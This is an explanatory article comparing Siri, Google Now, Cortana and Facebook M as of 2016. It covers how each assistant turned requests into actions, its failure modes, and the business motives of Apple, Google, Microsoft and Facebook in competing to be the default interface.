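# The personal digital assistants of 2016: Facebook M, Siri, Google Now, Cortana and the competition to become the default interface

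## What were the personal digital assistants of 2016?

A personal digital assistant is software that answers or acts on requests made in ordinary language, spoken or typed. (The handheld electronic organisers of the 1990s were also called personal digital assistants.) By 2016, Apple had Siri, Google had Google Now, Microsoft had Cortana, and Facebook was testing M. Each company hoped that people would turn to its assistant before opening an app or typing into a search box.

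| Assistant | Owner | Launch | Where it ran | How people reached it | Voice or text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | Apple | October 2011 | iPhone, later other Apple devices | Holding down the Home button | Mainly voice |
| Google Now | Google | June 2012 | Android phones and tablets, later the Chrome browser | The Google search box or a spoken query; some information appeared unasked | Both |
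| Cortana | Microsoft | April 2014 | Windows Phone, later Windows 10 computers | A tile on the Start screen or the search button | Both |
| M | Facebook | August 2015, as a small test | Facebook's Messenger app | A message, as to any other contact | Text |

Siri, the oldest of the four, began as an independent app (Nield, 2014, *Personal digital assistants, rise up!*), and Apple bought it in 2010. Apple (2011) released its own version as a beta only on the iPhone 4S and advertised it for calls, messages, reminders, directions and local businesses. Google Now relied more on proactive assistance, offering information or suggestions before anyone asked for them. Google's *Android @ I/O* (2012) described cards that appeared with the day's weather or the traffic on the way to work. Cortana combined the two approaches. M differed from all three because Facebook's own staff assisted the software,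 a contrast The Star's *Facebook testing personal digital assistant inside Messenger* (2015) drew the day after the launch.

The competition also included Alexa, the voice assistant on Amazon's Echo speakers, and Google Assistant, which Google released in October 2016 on its Pixel phones and Google Home speaker. *Trends on Tuesday* (2016), a post on a US government website, described Google Assistant as an enhanced, audio-driven version of Google Now.

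The main dates are these:

- **2010:** Apple buys Siri.
- **4 October 2011:** Apple announces the iPhone 4S with Siri. The phone goes on sale ten days later.
- **27 June 2012:** Google announces Google Now as part of Android 4.1.
- **September 2012:** Apple releases iOS 6, in which Siri can start a restaurant booking.
- **March 2014:** Google announces that Google Now's cards will also appear in Chrome.
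- **2 April 2014:** Microsoft unveils Cortana with Windows Phone 8.1.
- **26 August 2015:** Facebook begins its test of M with a few hundred people in the San Francisco Bay Area.
- **October 2016:** Google Assistant arrives on Pixel phones.
- **April 2017:** Facebook gives Messenger users in the United States "M Suggestions", an automated feature that proposes actions during a chat.
- **January 2018:** Facebook announces that it will close M.

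### From a spoken request to a booked table

Booking a restaurant table was a stock example of what an assistant was for, and Shum, He and Li (2018) still used it in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*. Every product that ran on software alone followed much the same steps to turn a request such as "book a table for two at seven" into a reservation. Jerome Bellegarda, an engineer at Apple, described the steps for Siri in a chapter of *Natural Interaction with Robots, Knowbots and Smartphones*, edited by Mariani, Rosset and colleagues (2014). Microsoft engineers Sarikaya, Crook and colleagues (2016) described them for Cortana in *An Overview of End-to-End Language Understanding and Dialog Management*.

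The first step is speech recognition, which turns sound into text. The recogniser produces several candidate transcriptions and scores how likely each one is. It can wrongly transcribe "seven" as "eleven", for example. Typed requests skip this step.

The second step works out what the person wants. Cortana's software reduced each request to three elements: a domain, an intent and a set of slots. An intent is the kind of request, such as "reserve a table". A domain is a group of related intents; Sarikaya and colleagues put restaurant reservations in a "local" domain, along with directions and traffic. Slots are the details that the intent needs. For the example, the result would look roughly like this:

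- domain: local
- intent: reserve a table
- slots: party size = 2, time = 7 p.m.

On its own, either "two" or "seven" could be the size of the party or the time. The software therefore labels the words as a sequence, so that "for" before "two" and "at" before "seven" help it tell which is which.

Cortana's software also kept several readings of a request, at least one for every domain, and passed them all to the services that might answer. A ranking model chose among them only after the services had responded. This delay raised the share of requests assigned to the right domain, averaged over ten domains, from 86.2% in the first pass to 93.1% in the final ranking. Most of the gain came from one domain, commands to change the device's settings, which the first pass often confused with web searches.

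The third step fills in whatever the request left out, which in the example is the restaurant and the day. In Bellegarda's diagram of Siri, the software checks whether its interpretation is complete and, if not, looks for the missing element in the context or asks the user. His example is "Schedule a meeting with John Monday at 2pm", where the software has to work out which John and which Monday are meant. The software can easily assume the day of the dinner but not the restaurant, so Cortana might show a numbered list of nearby places and let the person pick one by number, name or address. M did something similar with flowers, and according to Facebook it first asked about the budget and the destination.

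The fourth step is fulfilment, or carrying out the request, for which the assistants depended on other businesses. Apple's developer documentation defines a booking intent that includes the restaurant, date and time, so that a booking app can receive a finished request. The arrangement in iOS 6 was cruder. Laptop Mag's *How to Make Restraurant Reservations Using Siri in iOS 6* told readers to install the app of OpenTable, a reservation company, then hold down the Home button and speak. They then checked a card with the details, tapped "Make Reservation", and tapped again to confirm in OpenTable's app. According to iMore's *How to find restaurants, read reviews, and make reservations using Siri*, Siri could find the restaurant and the free times without that app but could not complete the booking. Cortana may not have got even that far. Sarikaya and colleagues mention reservations when they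 explain what a domain is, but the local tasks listed for their test data are only traffic, directions and searches for businesses and attractions. M went furthest, since a person at Facebook could make the booking. The Next Web's *Facebook's M is a Siri-like personal assistant for Messenger* (2015) gave the example of a surprise birthday dinner, with the table reserved, an Uber scheduled and cupcakes on their way.

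Last comes the reply, usually a card on the screen and, if the person had spoken, a sentence in a synthetic voice.

### When a step failed

When an assistant failed, it usually returned a page of web links. Sarikaya and colleagues describe web search as the fallback for any request that no specialised service can answer, and note that other assistants worked the same way. Even a correctly interpreted request could end in a web search. In their tests, the models correctly tagged "delete my 6am alarm" as a request to delete an alarm, but the alarm service could not yet delete alarms, so the user got web results. Human judges rated only 64.3% of the responses to alarm requests as successful. When the researchers left out requests that no service could yet handle, the figure rose to 92.9%.

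*Making Personal Digital Assistants Aware of What They Do Not Know* (Khan and Sarikaya, 2016) examined whether the web links Cortana returned were useful. The study used 318,100 spoken requests from Cortana's logs, each the first in a session, for which neither Cortana nor Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had a direct answer. Cortana responded to all of them with web results, and people clicked on a result 30.9% of the time. A missing click is weak evidence in any single case, because the person may have found the answer in the few lines under a link, but the low rate over such a large sample suggests that the links often didn't give people what they needed.

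The alternative was a screen that told the user the request had failed and offered to search the web. Judges who compared the two screens side by side for 2,500 requests preferred the links in 48.9% of cases. The better screen depended on what had gone wrong. When one person said "ATM", the recogniser produced "8am near me", and a web search for those words would not have helped. Another asked "Can Android use Cortana?", which the recogniser got right and a web page could answer. Khan and Sarikaya trained a classifier to choose the screen for each request, and its choices matched the judges' 72.0% of the time.

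A page of restaurant links may include the right places, but someone who wants a table at seven still has to choose one, open its site and make the booking themselves.

### The default assistant and the default interface

Companies were competing in two contests, though much of the coverage treated them as one. The first was to be the default assistant on a device, meaning the one it uses unless its owner changes the setting. The company that controls the device can choose the default. Siri was the default on the iPhone 4S from the day the phone went on sale. Nield, writing when Cortana was new, presented the choice of assistant as part of the choice of a phone, which is accurate for this first contest.

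The other goal was for assistants in general to become the default interface, the means people turn to first for most tasks on a device. No company can decide this, because it depends on the habits of millions of people. Microsoft's engineers cautiously called it "a claimed selling point" that people could get many things done through "a single entry point", meaning the button, phrase, search box or app through which a user reaches an assistant. Others wrote as if the change had already happened. Matsuyama and Papangelis introduced their workshop paper *The Future Directions of Dialogue-Based Intelligent Personal Assistants* by stating that the technology giants had made assistants "the front end of their services". That is true of what the companies had launched, but it leaves open whether people used assistants to reach those services.

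An assistant can be the default on a device without being the default interface, the place where people begin a task. Someone who owns an iPhone and always opens the OpenTable app by hand has Siri as the default assistant but touchscreen apps as the default interface. M was not the default assistant on any device, but Facebook wanted people to begin there. The number of phones with an assistant installed therefore bears only on which assistant is the default. Measuring the default interface would require knowing what share of everyday tasks people began by asking an assistant. That share would depend heavily on whether the assistant could complete the task, since a person who asks for a table and gets a page of links has a reason to open the booking app directly next time.

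### Four starting positions

Apple controlled the iPhone's hardware and operating system, so it could put Siri one press of the Home button away. It was weaker in the technology behind Siri. Nield cites Daniel Gleeson, an analyst at the research firm IHS, who pointed out that Apple relied on outside technology where its rivals had their own. Siri's voice recognition came from Nuance, and its search results came from Bing, a competitor's search engine.

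Google owned both a search engine and Android. Requests that its assistant passed to web search were still ordinary business for Google, which could also use its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts, to give a spoken answer above the list of results. Google Now used people's searches, travel routes and email to decide which cards to display. More than 400 million Android devices had been activated by June 2012, but not all of them got the assistant. Other manufacturers made most Android devices, and the first wave of the update that contained Google Now went to just three models.

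Microsoft owned an operating system and a search engine and had more than twenty years of speech recognition research, so it could put an assistant in front of users by default, as Apple did with a button and Google did with search. The Next Web's *Microsoft unveils Windows Phone 8.1 with personal assistant Cortana* (2014) reported that Cortana completely replaced the search function on Windows Phone. Microsoft's launch post quoted the research firm IDC, which had called Windows Phone the fastest-growing smartphone platform of 2013, but it grew from a small base and remained far behind Android and the iPhone. Microsoft's large audience was on desktop and laptop computers, which Cortana reached with Windows 10 in 2015.

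Facebook had no operating system, but it had Messenger, with about 700 million users, more than three times as many as two years earlier. Search Engine Land's *Look Out Siri, Google Now & Cortana* (2015) quoted a report in *Wired* which pointed out that people had to download an app and then open it before they could ask M for anything. David Marcus, who ran Messenger, hoped to overcome this with an assistant good enough to be the "first stop" for anyone looking to do or buy something. Fortune (2015) saw M as a challenge to Google's search advertising more than to Siri and Cortana, because those two had no advertising business attached. That is too simple for Cortana, since Bing sells advertising, but the comparison with Google fits Facebook's position well. Facebook had already tried to build a search business with Graph Search and had retreated from it. With M it was trying again from inside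 a messaging app, on phones where Apple or Google decided what the buttons did.

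## Why did each company want to own the assistant?

All four companies gave their assistants away, so each had to make money another way. Google sold advertising, Apple sold devices, Microsoft sold software and cloud computing, and Facebook hoped to profit when people used M to buy things. An assistant that gives a single good answer could therefore help Apple by making the iPhone more attractive, but hurt Google by replacing the search page where it sells ads.

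### Google had a search business to protect

Google earned $18.0 billion of its $20.1 billion revenue from advertising in the first three months of 2016, according to its parent company, Alphabet (2016). Of that advertising revenue, $14.3 billion came from ads on Google's own websites, including search and YouTube.

Search ads are valuable because they reach people who are about to buy something. Griffith (2015), in *Facebook, Google, and the battle for mobile intent*, gave the example of a hotel room in Tupelo, Mississippi. Few people ever look for one, but the town's hotels will pay a lot to reach those who do. Advertisers call such a sign commercial intent. (The term is narrower than the "intent" that an assistant's software detects.)

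Griffith argued that phones threatened this business because people had begun to search inside apps. Someone might look for the Tupelo room in Kayak, a travel app that already holds their credit card number, and Google would have no chance to show an ad. An assistant could make Google the starting point again. But the threat was hard to see in Google's accounts. On Alphabet's *Q3 2016 Earnings Call* (2016), finance chief Ruth Porat named mobile search as the main source of growth, and revenue from Google's own websites had risen 23% in a year. People may well have been searching more both in apps and on Google.

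Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented the assistant as the next stage of search. "It's not enough to give them links," he told developers in May 2016, according to Search Engine Land's *Meet Google assistant*. In his demonstration he asked about films showing nearby, then said he wanted something suitable for children, and the assistant offered to sell him tickets. The software had to remember the first request to interpret the second. This kind of memory was part of what Pichai meant by an "individual Google" for each user, a phrase that Michigan Public's *With New Products, Google Flexes Muscles To Competitors, Regulators* reported from the same event. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he wanted a continuing dialogue in which the assistant understood each person's context and helped them get things done.

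Pichai (2016) repeated the aim in *A personal Google, just for you* in October, when Google launched its Pixel phone and Home speaker. He wrote that Google's first users had mostly sat at desktop computers and looked for answers among blue links, whereas people now wanted help in cars, classrooms and homes. One assistant would serve them in all these places. Pichai presented this as a benefit to users, but it could also benefit Google commercially, since a person who can ask Google anything, anywhere, has less reason to start with Kayak. Michigan Public described the assistant as an attempt to deepen Google's relationship with its customers, at a time when European regulators were already criticising the company for pulling people into bundles of its products.

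### Facebook wanted the moment before a purchase

Facebook had a large advertising business, with 76% of its ad revenue coming from mobile devices. Most of that business depended on attention, because companies paid to reach people who had opened Facebook for some other reason. Commercial intent is worth more per person than attention, and M was a way to get it. David Marcus told *Wired* that M would capture people's intent. "Intent often leads to buying something, or to a transaction," he said, and he saw this as an opportunity for Facebook to make money over time.

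Marcus did not say how Facebook would charge. It could have charged hotels to appear in M's suggestions or taken a share of each sale. The BBC's *Facebook M* (2015) suggested payments as a third possibility, because Marcus had come to Facebook from PayPal.

Griffith took the plan seriously but doubted M would last, and thought people might forget it within weeks. Facebook had abandoned many products, and the most relevant was Graph Search. Reviewers admired it when it launched in 2013, and one *Wired* writer said it had made him a Facebook addict. A year later Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, admitted that it would be "generous" to say it worked half the time.

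The comparison with Graph Search fits Facebook's motive better than it fits the way M was likely to fail. Graph Search often gave poor results, whereas M had human trainers who could step in when the software failed. M was therefore less likely to disappoint users but more likely to cost too much. Griffith took the expense as a sign that Facebook expected a large payoff. When the BBC asked about the people behind M, Facebook replied that the system would automate more of the work as it learned, making the service faster and available to more people. The whole business case depended on that forecast.

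### Apple sold devices

Apple had the simplest motive, which was to sell iPhones. Stratechery's *Google and the Limits of Strategy* (2016) contrasted Apple's costs with Google's. Apple spends money on every phone it makes and recovers it by selling the phone at a premium, so it needs features that other phones lack. Google's costs are mostly fixed, in research and data centres, so it profits by reaching as many people as possible on any device. Siri paid for itself if it helped persuade people to buy an iPhone or stay with one, so it did not have to earn anything from individual requests, and Apple had no reason to offer it on Android.

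Apple also had a recent reason to avoid depending on Google for such features. Google had limited the spoken, turn-by-turn directions in its maps to Android phones. In 2012 Apple replaced Google's maps with its own as the iPhone's default, and Google lost a great deal of data about where iPhone owners went. Stratechery acknowledges that Apple, which had bought a mapping company in 2009, might have made the switch anyway.

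An outside analyst inferred this motive from how Apple made its money. It fits Apple's public position, since chief executive Tim Cook had often criticised Google for making money from its users, according to 9to5Google's *Google's Android and Chrome lead comments on Apple relationship*. But Apple also benefited from search advertising, because Google paid it to remain the iPhone's default search engine.

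### Microsoft wanted a layer above the phone

Microsoft had an assistant but few phones to put it on. Steve Ballmer, Satya Nadella's predecessor as chief executive, admitted in 2014 that the company had failed to anticipate the rise of mobile computing (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft's Future Involves A Lot of Talking*). Sales of new PCs were falling too. Microsoft therefore released Cortana as an app for iPhones and Android phones. Nadella explained the decision on 30 March 2016 at Build, the company's developer conference, saying that a useful assistant "has to be about you, not a single device" (Microsoft, 2016, *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson*).

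If people reached businesses through an assistant that worked on every device, it would matter less whose phone they carried. Microsoft could then earn money in several ways. Ross MacMillan, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, said that connecting Cortana to other companies' software could increase the use of Microsoft's services and make them more valuable (Bailey, 2016, *Microsoft pitches smart chats with computers*). Microsoft was also releasing tools for building that software, and many of them ran on Azure, its cloud computing business.

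### Conversation as a platform

Nadella called the larger idea "conversation as a platform". A platform is a base on which other companies build products, as developers build programs for Windows, and here the base would be ordinary language. He predicted that the change could be as profound as the arrival of windows and icons, the web, or touchscreens. He described his colleague Qi Lu's 80-year-old mother, who lived in China. She had never become comfortable with web links or with finding apps, but she used the messaging app WeChat to talk to relatives, businesses and bots.

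A bot, in Nadella's sense, is a program that people use by chatting with it. His model had three kinds of participant:

- **People**, who talk to one another through services such as Skype, Microsoft's calling and messaging service.
- **A personal digital assistant**, which knows its user and works on all of that person's devices.
- **Bots**, each of which handles the business of one company or service, as an app does.

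People could talk to each other, to their assistant or directly to a bot, and the assistant could use bots on their behalf. Nadella compared bots to applications and assistants to "meta apps" or new browsers. The browser comparison is more revealing because a browser contains none of the websites people visit, yet its owner has a strong position because people reach those sites through it.

Lilian Rincon of the Skype team then demonstrated the idea by arranging a trip to a conference in Dublin:

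1. Her boss sent a video message about the conference. Skype transcribed it, and Cortana highlighted the conference's name when it came up in the chat.
2. Rincon asked Cortana to block her calendar from 10 to 12 April. She did not mention Dublin, because Cortana had taken the location from the earlier conversation.
3. Cortana suggested the bot of Westin, the hotel chain where she usually stayed, and brought it into the chat. It passed on the city and the dates so that she didn't have to repeat them.
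4. The bot offered rooms. Rincon chose one and confirmed, and the bot left the conversation.
5. Cortana reminded her of a friend in Dublin and drafted a message about the visit.

Rincon never opened a hotel app or compared hotels. The assistant controlled her introduction to the hotel, and that control gives the assistant's owner considerable power over businesses. The assistant also controlled what businesses learned about her. Earlier in the demonstration, a bakery's bot asked for her location for a delivery, and Cortana asked her before sharing it.

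Vanian pointed out that everything worked smoothly because this was only a demonstration. He added that the plan would fail unless outside developers built good bots. A week earlier, Microsoft had withdrawn Tay, an experimental chatbot that Twitter users had taught to make offensive statements. Nadella acknowledged that Tay was "not up to this mark" and said the company was back at the drawing board.

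Microsoft used human workers to handle the more ordinary failures. In another demonstration that morning, a pizza-ordering bot failed to recognise Moscone, the San Francisco conference centre, as a delivery location because it had classified the word as a person's name. The bot passed the order to a worker, who corrected the label, and the correction became training data for the bot. Facebook was using a similar method with M, but Microsoft expected the companies that owned the bots to pay for the workers.

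### One answer leaves no room for paid links

The hotel booking also shows why assistants and search advertising fit together badly. On a search page, several Dublin hotels can bid for places near the top, and they pay Google when the traveller clicks on their ads. This depends on a page with room for several choices and a traveller who hasn't yet chosen. Rincon's conversation involved only one hotel chain, and no other hotel had a chance to bid.

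Google's search page had long had an "I'm Feeling Lucky" button that took people straight to the first result. Stratechery observed that Google earned nothing from these searches, because users never saw a choice of links and so could not click on an ad. A spoken assistant creates the same problem with every question it answers, and Stratechery asked, "where do the ads go?"

Stratechery expected that replacing ads sold by the click with a commission on each sale would bring in less money. A hotel bids for a click knowing that the customer may return for years, while a commission pays only for the one booking.

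A rough calculation shows how much was at stake. Google's own websites earned $16.1 billion in the third quarter of 2016. Suppose that the searches behind one-fifth of that income moved to an assistant, and that commissions recovered a quarter of the lost money. These fractions are not estimates, but they make the scale visible:

$16.1 billion × 0.20 × 0.75 ≈ $2.4 billion per quarter

Alphabet's operating income for that quarter was $5.8 billion. If Google lost a fifth of the revenue from its websites, its payments to partners for sending it searchers would also fall, but research and data centres would cost about the same. The loss could therefore cut Alphabet's operating income by as much as two-fifths.

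How much Google would lose depended on which searches moved to assistants. If only the unprofitable ones moved, it would lose almost nothing. Michigan Public reported that people already spoke 20% of their queries on Google's mobile app and Android phones, but this does not mean that 20% of Google's advertising income was at risk, because nobody buys ads against a request to set an alarm or text a parent. In October 2016, Peter Stabler, an analyst at Wells Fargo, asked Pichai whether voice queries were a risk or were mostly less commercial.

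Holding back was also risky for Google. If people wanted single answers, a rival's assistant could supply them, and Google would lose both the advertising and the user. On Alphabet's (2017) next earnings call, Mark Mahaney of RBC warned that competitors seemed to be outselling Google's home devices by about ten to one. He could imagine another company owning voice search in the home within five years.

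Google responded partly by trying to make money from selling phones, as Apple did. The Pixel cost $649, the same as an iPhone, and at first it was the only phone with Google Assistant built in. Stratechery described this as a brave change for a company that had always tried to reach everyone, but doubted that Google's culture suited selling phones. iPhone owners would still have to download a separate app to use Google's assistant.

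Pichai did not accept that voice was a threat. He told Stabler that phones had not replaced desktop computers but had "expanded the pie", and he expected voice to do the same. The comparison does not fully answer the objection, because a phone search still produces a page of links and ads. He gave a better answer in January 2017, when he said that a spoken question is only one part of what a person is trying to do, and that the same person may later continue on a phone. The phone has a screen, so Google could still show ads at the point of purchase. But he did not explain what would happen when the assistant completed the purchase itself, as Cortana had done in the hotel demonstration. When the question came up again later, Business Insider concluded that he had no clear answer yet. Pichai said that if Google built something that worked for users at scale, "the monetization will follow".

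The problem returned with generative AI, which can write a complete answer to almost any question. In Stratechery's *Google's True Moonshot* (2023), the same analyst wrote that the issues he had raised in 2016 had become much clearer. Google's results so far support Pichai. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that revenue from search and related services had grown 17% in a year, while people were adopting AI Overviews and AI Mode, which put AI-written answers into Google's search. But those answers appear on a screen, which still has space for advertisements. The 2016 objection remains strongest for voice, because a speaker that reads out one answer has no such space.

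## How did Siri, Google Now and Cortana differ?

Siri began as a program that carried out tasks on request, while Google Now began as one that predicted what people would search for next. Cortana combined a reactive system, which answered requests, with a separate proactive system, which offered information without being asked.

### Siri matched requests to services

Siri grew out of CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes), a project at SRI International, a research institute in California. SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* cites a 2003 contract for the work from DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010), the plan for a company took shape only after Dag Kittlaus joined in mid-2007 and put together a working demonstration. Adam Cheyer, a CALO engineer, left SRI to lead engineering at the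 new company, and Tom Gruber joined to design how people would use the product. They named it Siri in tribute to SRI, and Xconomy reports that the company had raised $24 million in two rounds by November 2009.

The app came out for the iPhone in February 2010. It could find a restaurant table through OpenTable or a cab through TaxiMagic. That month Cheyer and Gruber presented it to Ontolog Forum, an online community of specialists, as "An Ontology-driven Application for the Masses". An ontology is a structured model of a subject that lists its main concepts and links related ones. For dining out, it would link a reservation to a restaurant, a party size and a time.

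Siri's ontologies were also programs. Cheyer and Didier Guzzoni called them "active ontologies" in Apple's patent *Method and apparatus for building an intelligent automated assistant*, which goes back to a 2005 application. Each concept in the model does some of the processing. Given "book a table for two at seven", the party-size concept would pick out "two", the time concept would pick out "seven", and both would pass their results to the reservation concept. Outside services register with the part of the model that covers their subject, so a booking company would register under restaurants. Once the reservation has enough detail, the software can send it to that company. If the restaurant is missing, the software can use the gap in the model to determine what to ask the user.

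Guzzoni, Baur and Cheyer, in *Modeling Human-Agent Interaction with Active Ontologies*, argued that assistants would have to deal naturally with both people and the information around them. An active ontology handled both in one structure, but someone had to build a model for each subject by hand. Cheyer, Brigham and colleagues (2014), in *Service orchestration for intelligent automated assistant*, later patented a way for Apple's software to coordinate several services, so that a request for dinner might draw on one company for reviews and another for available tables.

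Apple bought Siri in April 2010, and the original app was still on sale that June, according to Xconomy. The iPhone 4S version used licensed speech recognition, which Apple replaced for American users on 30 July 2014 and for the rest of the world on 15 August. The new system used neural networks, which learn patterns from large numbers of examples, along with some of the older statistical techniques. Apple did not disclose the change until two years later, when executives described it to the journalist Steven Levy. The Loop's *The iBrain is here* (2016) quoted Levy's remark that outsiders had thought Apple was behind in artificial intelligence.

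Alex Acero, who led Apple's speech team, told Levy that the error rate had fallen by a factor of two in every language, and by more in many of them. Eddy Cue, a senior vice president, said the jump was so large that his team would have repeated the test to check for a misplaced decimal point. MacRumors' *Apple's Machine Learning Has Cut Siri's Error Rate* (2016) reported both claims. Apple did not give the starting rate, describe the test or define an error. Acero attributed the gain mostly to deep learning, combined with the way Apple had tuned the whole product, so the figure does not show how much the neural networks contributed on their own. MacStories pointed out that earlier evidence of Siri's improvement had been "largely anecdotal". Acero's figure was better evidence, but nobody outside Apple could check it.

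Apple's claim to have halved Siri's error rate is hard to judge without the starting rate. If Siri had misheard one word in ten, and errors fell on words independently, it would have transcribed a six-word request perfectly 53% of the time, and halving the error rate would have raised that to 74%. If it had misheard one word in 25, the same change would have raised the figure from 78% to 89%, an improvement users would have noticed much less.

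The claim also applied only to Siri's conversion of speech into text. Apple began to use machine learning to interpret requests in November 2014, and introduced a version with deeper networks a year later. Cue demonstrated this to Levy by saying "Send Jane twenty dollars with Square Cash" and then "Shoot twenty bucks to my wife", which produced the same result. Software that relies on hand-built models handles such variation badly unless its builders anticipated the wording. Apple gave no figures for how often Siri interpreted requests correctly after these changes.

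### Google Now guessed the next search

Google Now began as a side project by two members of the Google Maps team, Baris Gultekin and Andrew Kirmse. Its software had to decide which card a person needed and when.

Google Now's simplest cards combined a few facts. Google's guidebook for its Nexus 4 phone, available on ManualsLib, gives the example of the morning commute, when the software used the time of day, the phone's current location and its location history to show traffic on the way to work. Calendar entries produced appointment reminders, and search history produced sports results. For a flight, the software found the confirmation message in Gmail and compared the flight details with public information about delays. Android Central's *The ultimate guide to Google Now cards* explained that a card stayed hidden if the mail and calendar held nothing relevant to it.

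Search Engine Land's *The Amazing "Google Now"*, written when the service reached the iPhone in 2013, gives an example of Google Now anticipating a request. The writer had misremembered the time of his flight and left an event at Facebook in a panic. When he opened Google Now to ask for directions to the airport in San Jose, the route and travel time were already on the screen. The service also made poor guesses. Because he had once attended a conference at Chelsea Football Club, it treated him as a fan of the team.

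Search history was harder to use than a calendar because searches don't come with labels. Guha, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *User Modeling for a Personal Assistant*, described the system that Google built to sort them. It looked through several months of a person's searches for three kinds of pattern: tasks, such as planning a trip to Paris; interests, such as a football team; and habits, such as checking share prices. It worked in this order:

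1. The software treated each search, with its results and any clicks, as one observation.
2. It compared observations by the words, results, places and topics they shared, and by how close together in time they were.
3. It merged similar observations into groups, then merged similar groups.
4. It labelled each group by subject, and dropped groups about health and other sensitive subjects.
5. It looked for new information that matched a group, such as a concert by an artist the person had searched for.

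The comparison produced a single score for each pair of groups:

similarity = w₀ + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v measures how alike the two groups are in one respect, such as shared words, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each w is a weight the software learned from labelled examples. A score above zero generally meant the groups belonged together.

Google also had to decide how much weight to give each feature that two searches shared, such as a word or a clicked site. It measured how often two searches by one person that shared the feature belonged to the same group. By this measure, "shoes" deserved a high weight. Search engines often give more weight to rare words, which would make "Ecco shoes" and "Rockport shoes" look unrelated because the brand names are rare and don't match, even though the person is shopping for shoes. Two clicks on pages at insideevs.com, a specialist site, scored 0.83,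 whereas two clicks on Wikipedia scored less than 0.1.

To test the grouping, the researchers chose 500 people and 50 pairs of observations from each, and asked three raters whether each pair belonged together. They kept only the 12,181 pairs on which all three raters agreed. When the system grouped a pair, the raters agreed 89.4% of the time, and it found 87.8% of the pairs that the raters had matched. These results are good, but they cover only the easier half of the sample. The test also measured only the grouping, and a correctly identified interest in a band can still lead to a card the user doesn't want.

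The study shows why Google Now needed so much search history. In this sample, which favoured active users, half of all searches belonged to groups that spanned more than a month. A person may search for an artist long before that artist plays nearby, so a system with only a week of searches could not use that search to suggest the concert.

In January 2015, Google added cards from 40 other companies' apps, including ones for music and last-minute hotel deals. Now on Tap, which Google announced that May and released with Android 6.0 in the autumn, let Google Now use the contents of the screen. A person reading a message about a film could hold down the Home button, and the software would identify the film and show reviews or a trailer. In Google's demonstration, a user playing a song by the musician Skrillex asked "What's his real name?", and the software used what was on the screen to determine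 who "his" meant. Now on Tap was partly reactive and partly proactive, because people had to press a button but didn't have to say what they wanted.

### Google Assistant added conversation

Google announced its Assistant on 18 May 2016. Google's spoken search could already handle some follow-up questions, such as "How tall is he?" after a question about a person. The Assistant made this kind of conversation the main way to use the product. In Pichai's film demonstration, a question led to an offer of tickets within one conversation. With Google Now, the user would have had to tap a card and continue in a website or app.

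The Assistant also appeared in places where Google Now's cards made little sense. At the same event, Google announced the Home speaker, which had no screen, and Allo, a messaging app in which people could type to the Assistant during a chat. On the Pixel phone that October, holding down the Home button opened the Assistant, while on other Android phones it still opened Now on Tap. The cards remained in Google's search app. Google had therefore moved towards Siri's approach, in which people ask first, and gave less prominence to the cards that had distinguished Google Now.

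### Cortana ranked competing answers

Cortana could offer help without being asked in several ways. Users could tie a reminder to a place or a person as well as to a time, so a note about a birthday present might appear during the next call with a sister. *The Technology Behind Personal Digital Assistants* (Sarikaya, 2017) describes the general method, in which the user sets a condition and the software monitors the relevant signals and acts when the condition becomes true. A condition can combine several signals. An alert to leave for the airport, for instance, needs the departure time, the phone's location and the travel time.

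The software could also make inferences from a phone's location. If a phone spent nearly every weekday from nine to five in one place for several weeks, that place was probably the owner's workplace, and Cortana could show the traffic before the usual commute. New users had no such record, so they could choose their interests from a list.

In *Analyzing and Predicting Task Reminders*, Graus, Bennett and colleagues (2016) examined a sample of Cortana reminders from a six-month period and found that time-based reminders were the most common. Reminders tied to places and people therefore set Cortana apart more in advertising than in daily use, at least by number. Cortana could also recognise an encounter with someone only if the phone detected it. Brewer, Morris and Lindley (2017) studied what people want to remember and suggested that reminder systems could draw on conversation, much of which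 takes place away from any phone.

For spoken and typed requests, Cortana's software waited for several services to respond or decline before it chose an answer. A ranking model used more than 1,000 signals to score every combination of a response and an interpretation of the request. A final stage usually chose the highest-scoring combination, but could ask the user to confirm if the top two scores were close.

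Microsoft's ranking model used signals such as whether a service had found any results and whether the request fitted the previous one. Most of these signals did not depend on the wording of the request, so Microsoft could use the model in several languages.

Sarikaya also gives the mathematics. In principle, the software should choose the response R that has the highest value of

P(R | Q, B₁, …, Bₙ, B)

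This is the probability that R is the right response, given the request Q, the state of each service's part of the conversation (B₁ for weather, B₂ for the calendar, and so on) and the state of the whole conversation (B). That is too hard to calculate for many services at once, so Cortana's engineers simplified it by letting each service i work out its own response from P(R | Q, Bᵢ, B). The ranking model then compared the results. Because the services worked in parallel, Microsoft could add more without slowing the whole system much.

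The ranking method helped most clearly with follow-up questions. "What about the weekend?" is about the weather if the user has just asked for the forecast in New York, but about the calendar if they have just asked "How is my schedule?". *Hypotheses Ranking for Robust Domain Classification And Tracking in Dialogue Systems* (Robichaud, Crook and colleagues, 2014) compared the method with classifiers that already took the previous domain into account. Ranking reduced the share of opening requests assigned to the wrong domain only slightly, from 7.61% to 6.95%. For later requests in the same session, it reduced that share from 15.33% to 10.59%. It corrected the classifiers' errors on 6.00% of later requests but introduced new errors on 1.27%. The test used text, so it does not show how well the method coped with speech recognition errors.

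A separate component decided which details to carry forward. In an example from Sarikaya and colleagues, someone asks for French restaurants in Seattle and then says "how about chinese". The software keeps Seattle and restaurants, and changes the cuisine. Cortana could therefore do a version of what Google emphasised in its Assistant, but only for the kinds of request its services supported.

Ranking improved domain accuracy far more than it improved full interpretations of requests. In the 2016 tests, the share of requests with domain, intent and slots all correct rose by only 1.7 percentage points, from 76.5% to 78.2%. Commands to change device settings explain much of the difference. Ranking raised domain accuracy for them from 35.7% to 84.8%, but the software identified the correct intent in only 39.6% of cases. It often identified a request to change a setting without identifying which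 change the person wanted. A ranking model can choose only from the interpretations it receives, and for these commands the correct one was often missing.

Microsoft brought Cortana from Windows Phone to Windows 10 computers in July 2015, and to iPhones and Android phones that December. Someone could ask a Windows computer for a reminder to buy milk and receive it on an iPhone at the shop. But the phone apps could do less than the Windows versions. When Microsoft announced them, it said they would not at first be able to open other apps, change the phone's settings or respond to "Hey Cortana", because Apple and Google did not give outside apps enough access to the phone.

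### Four design choices

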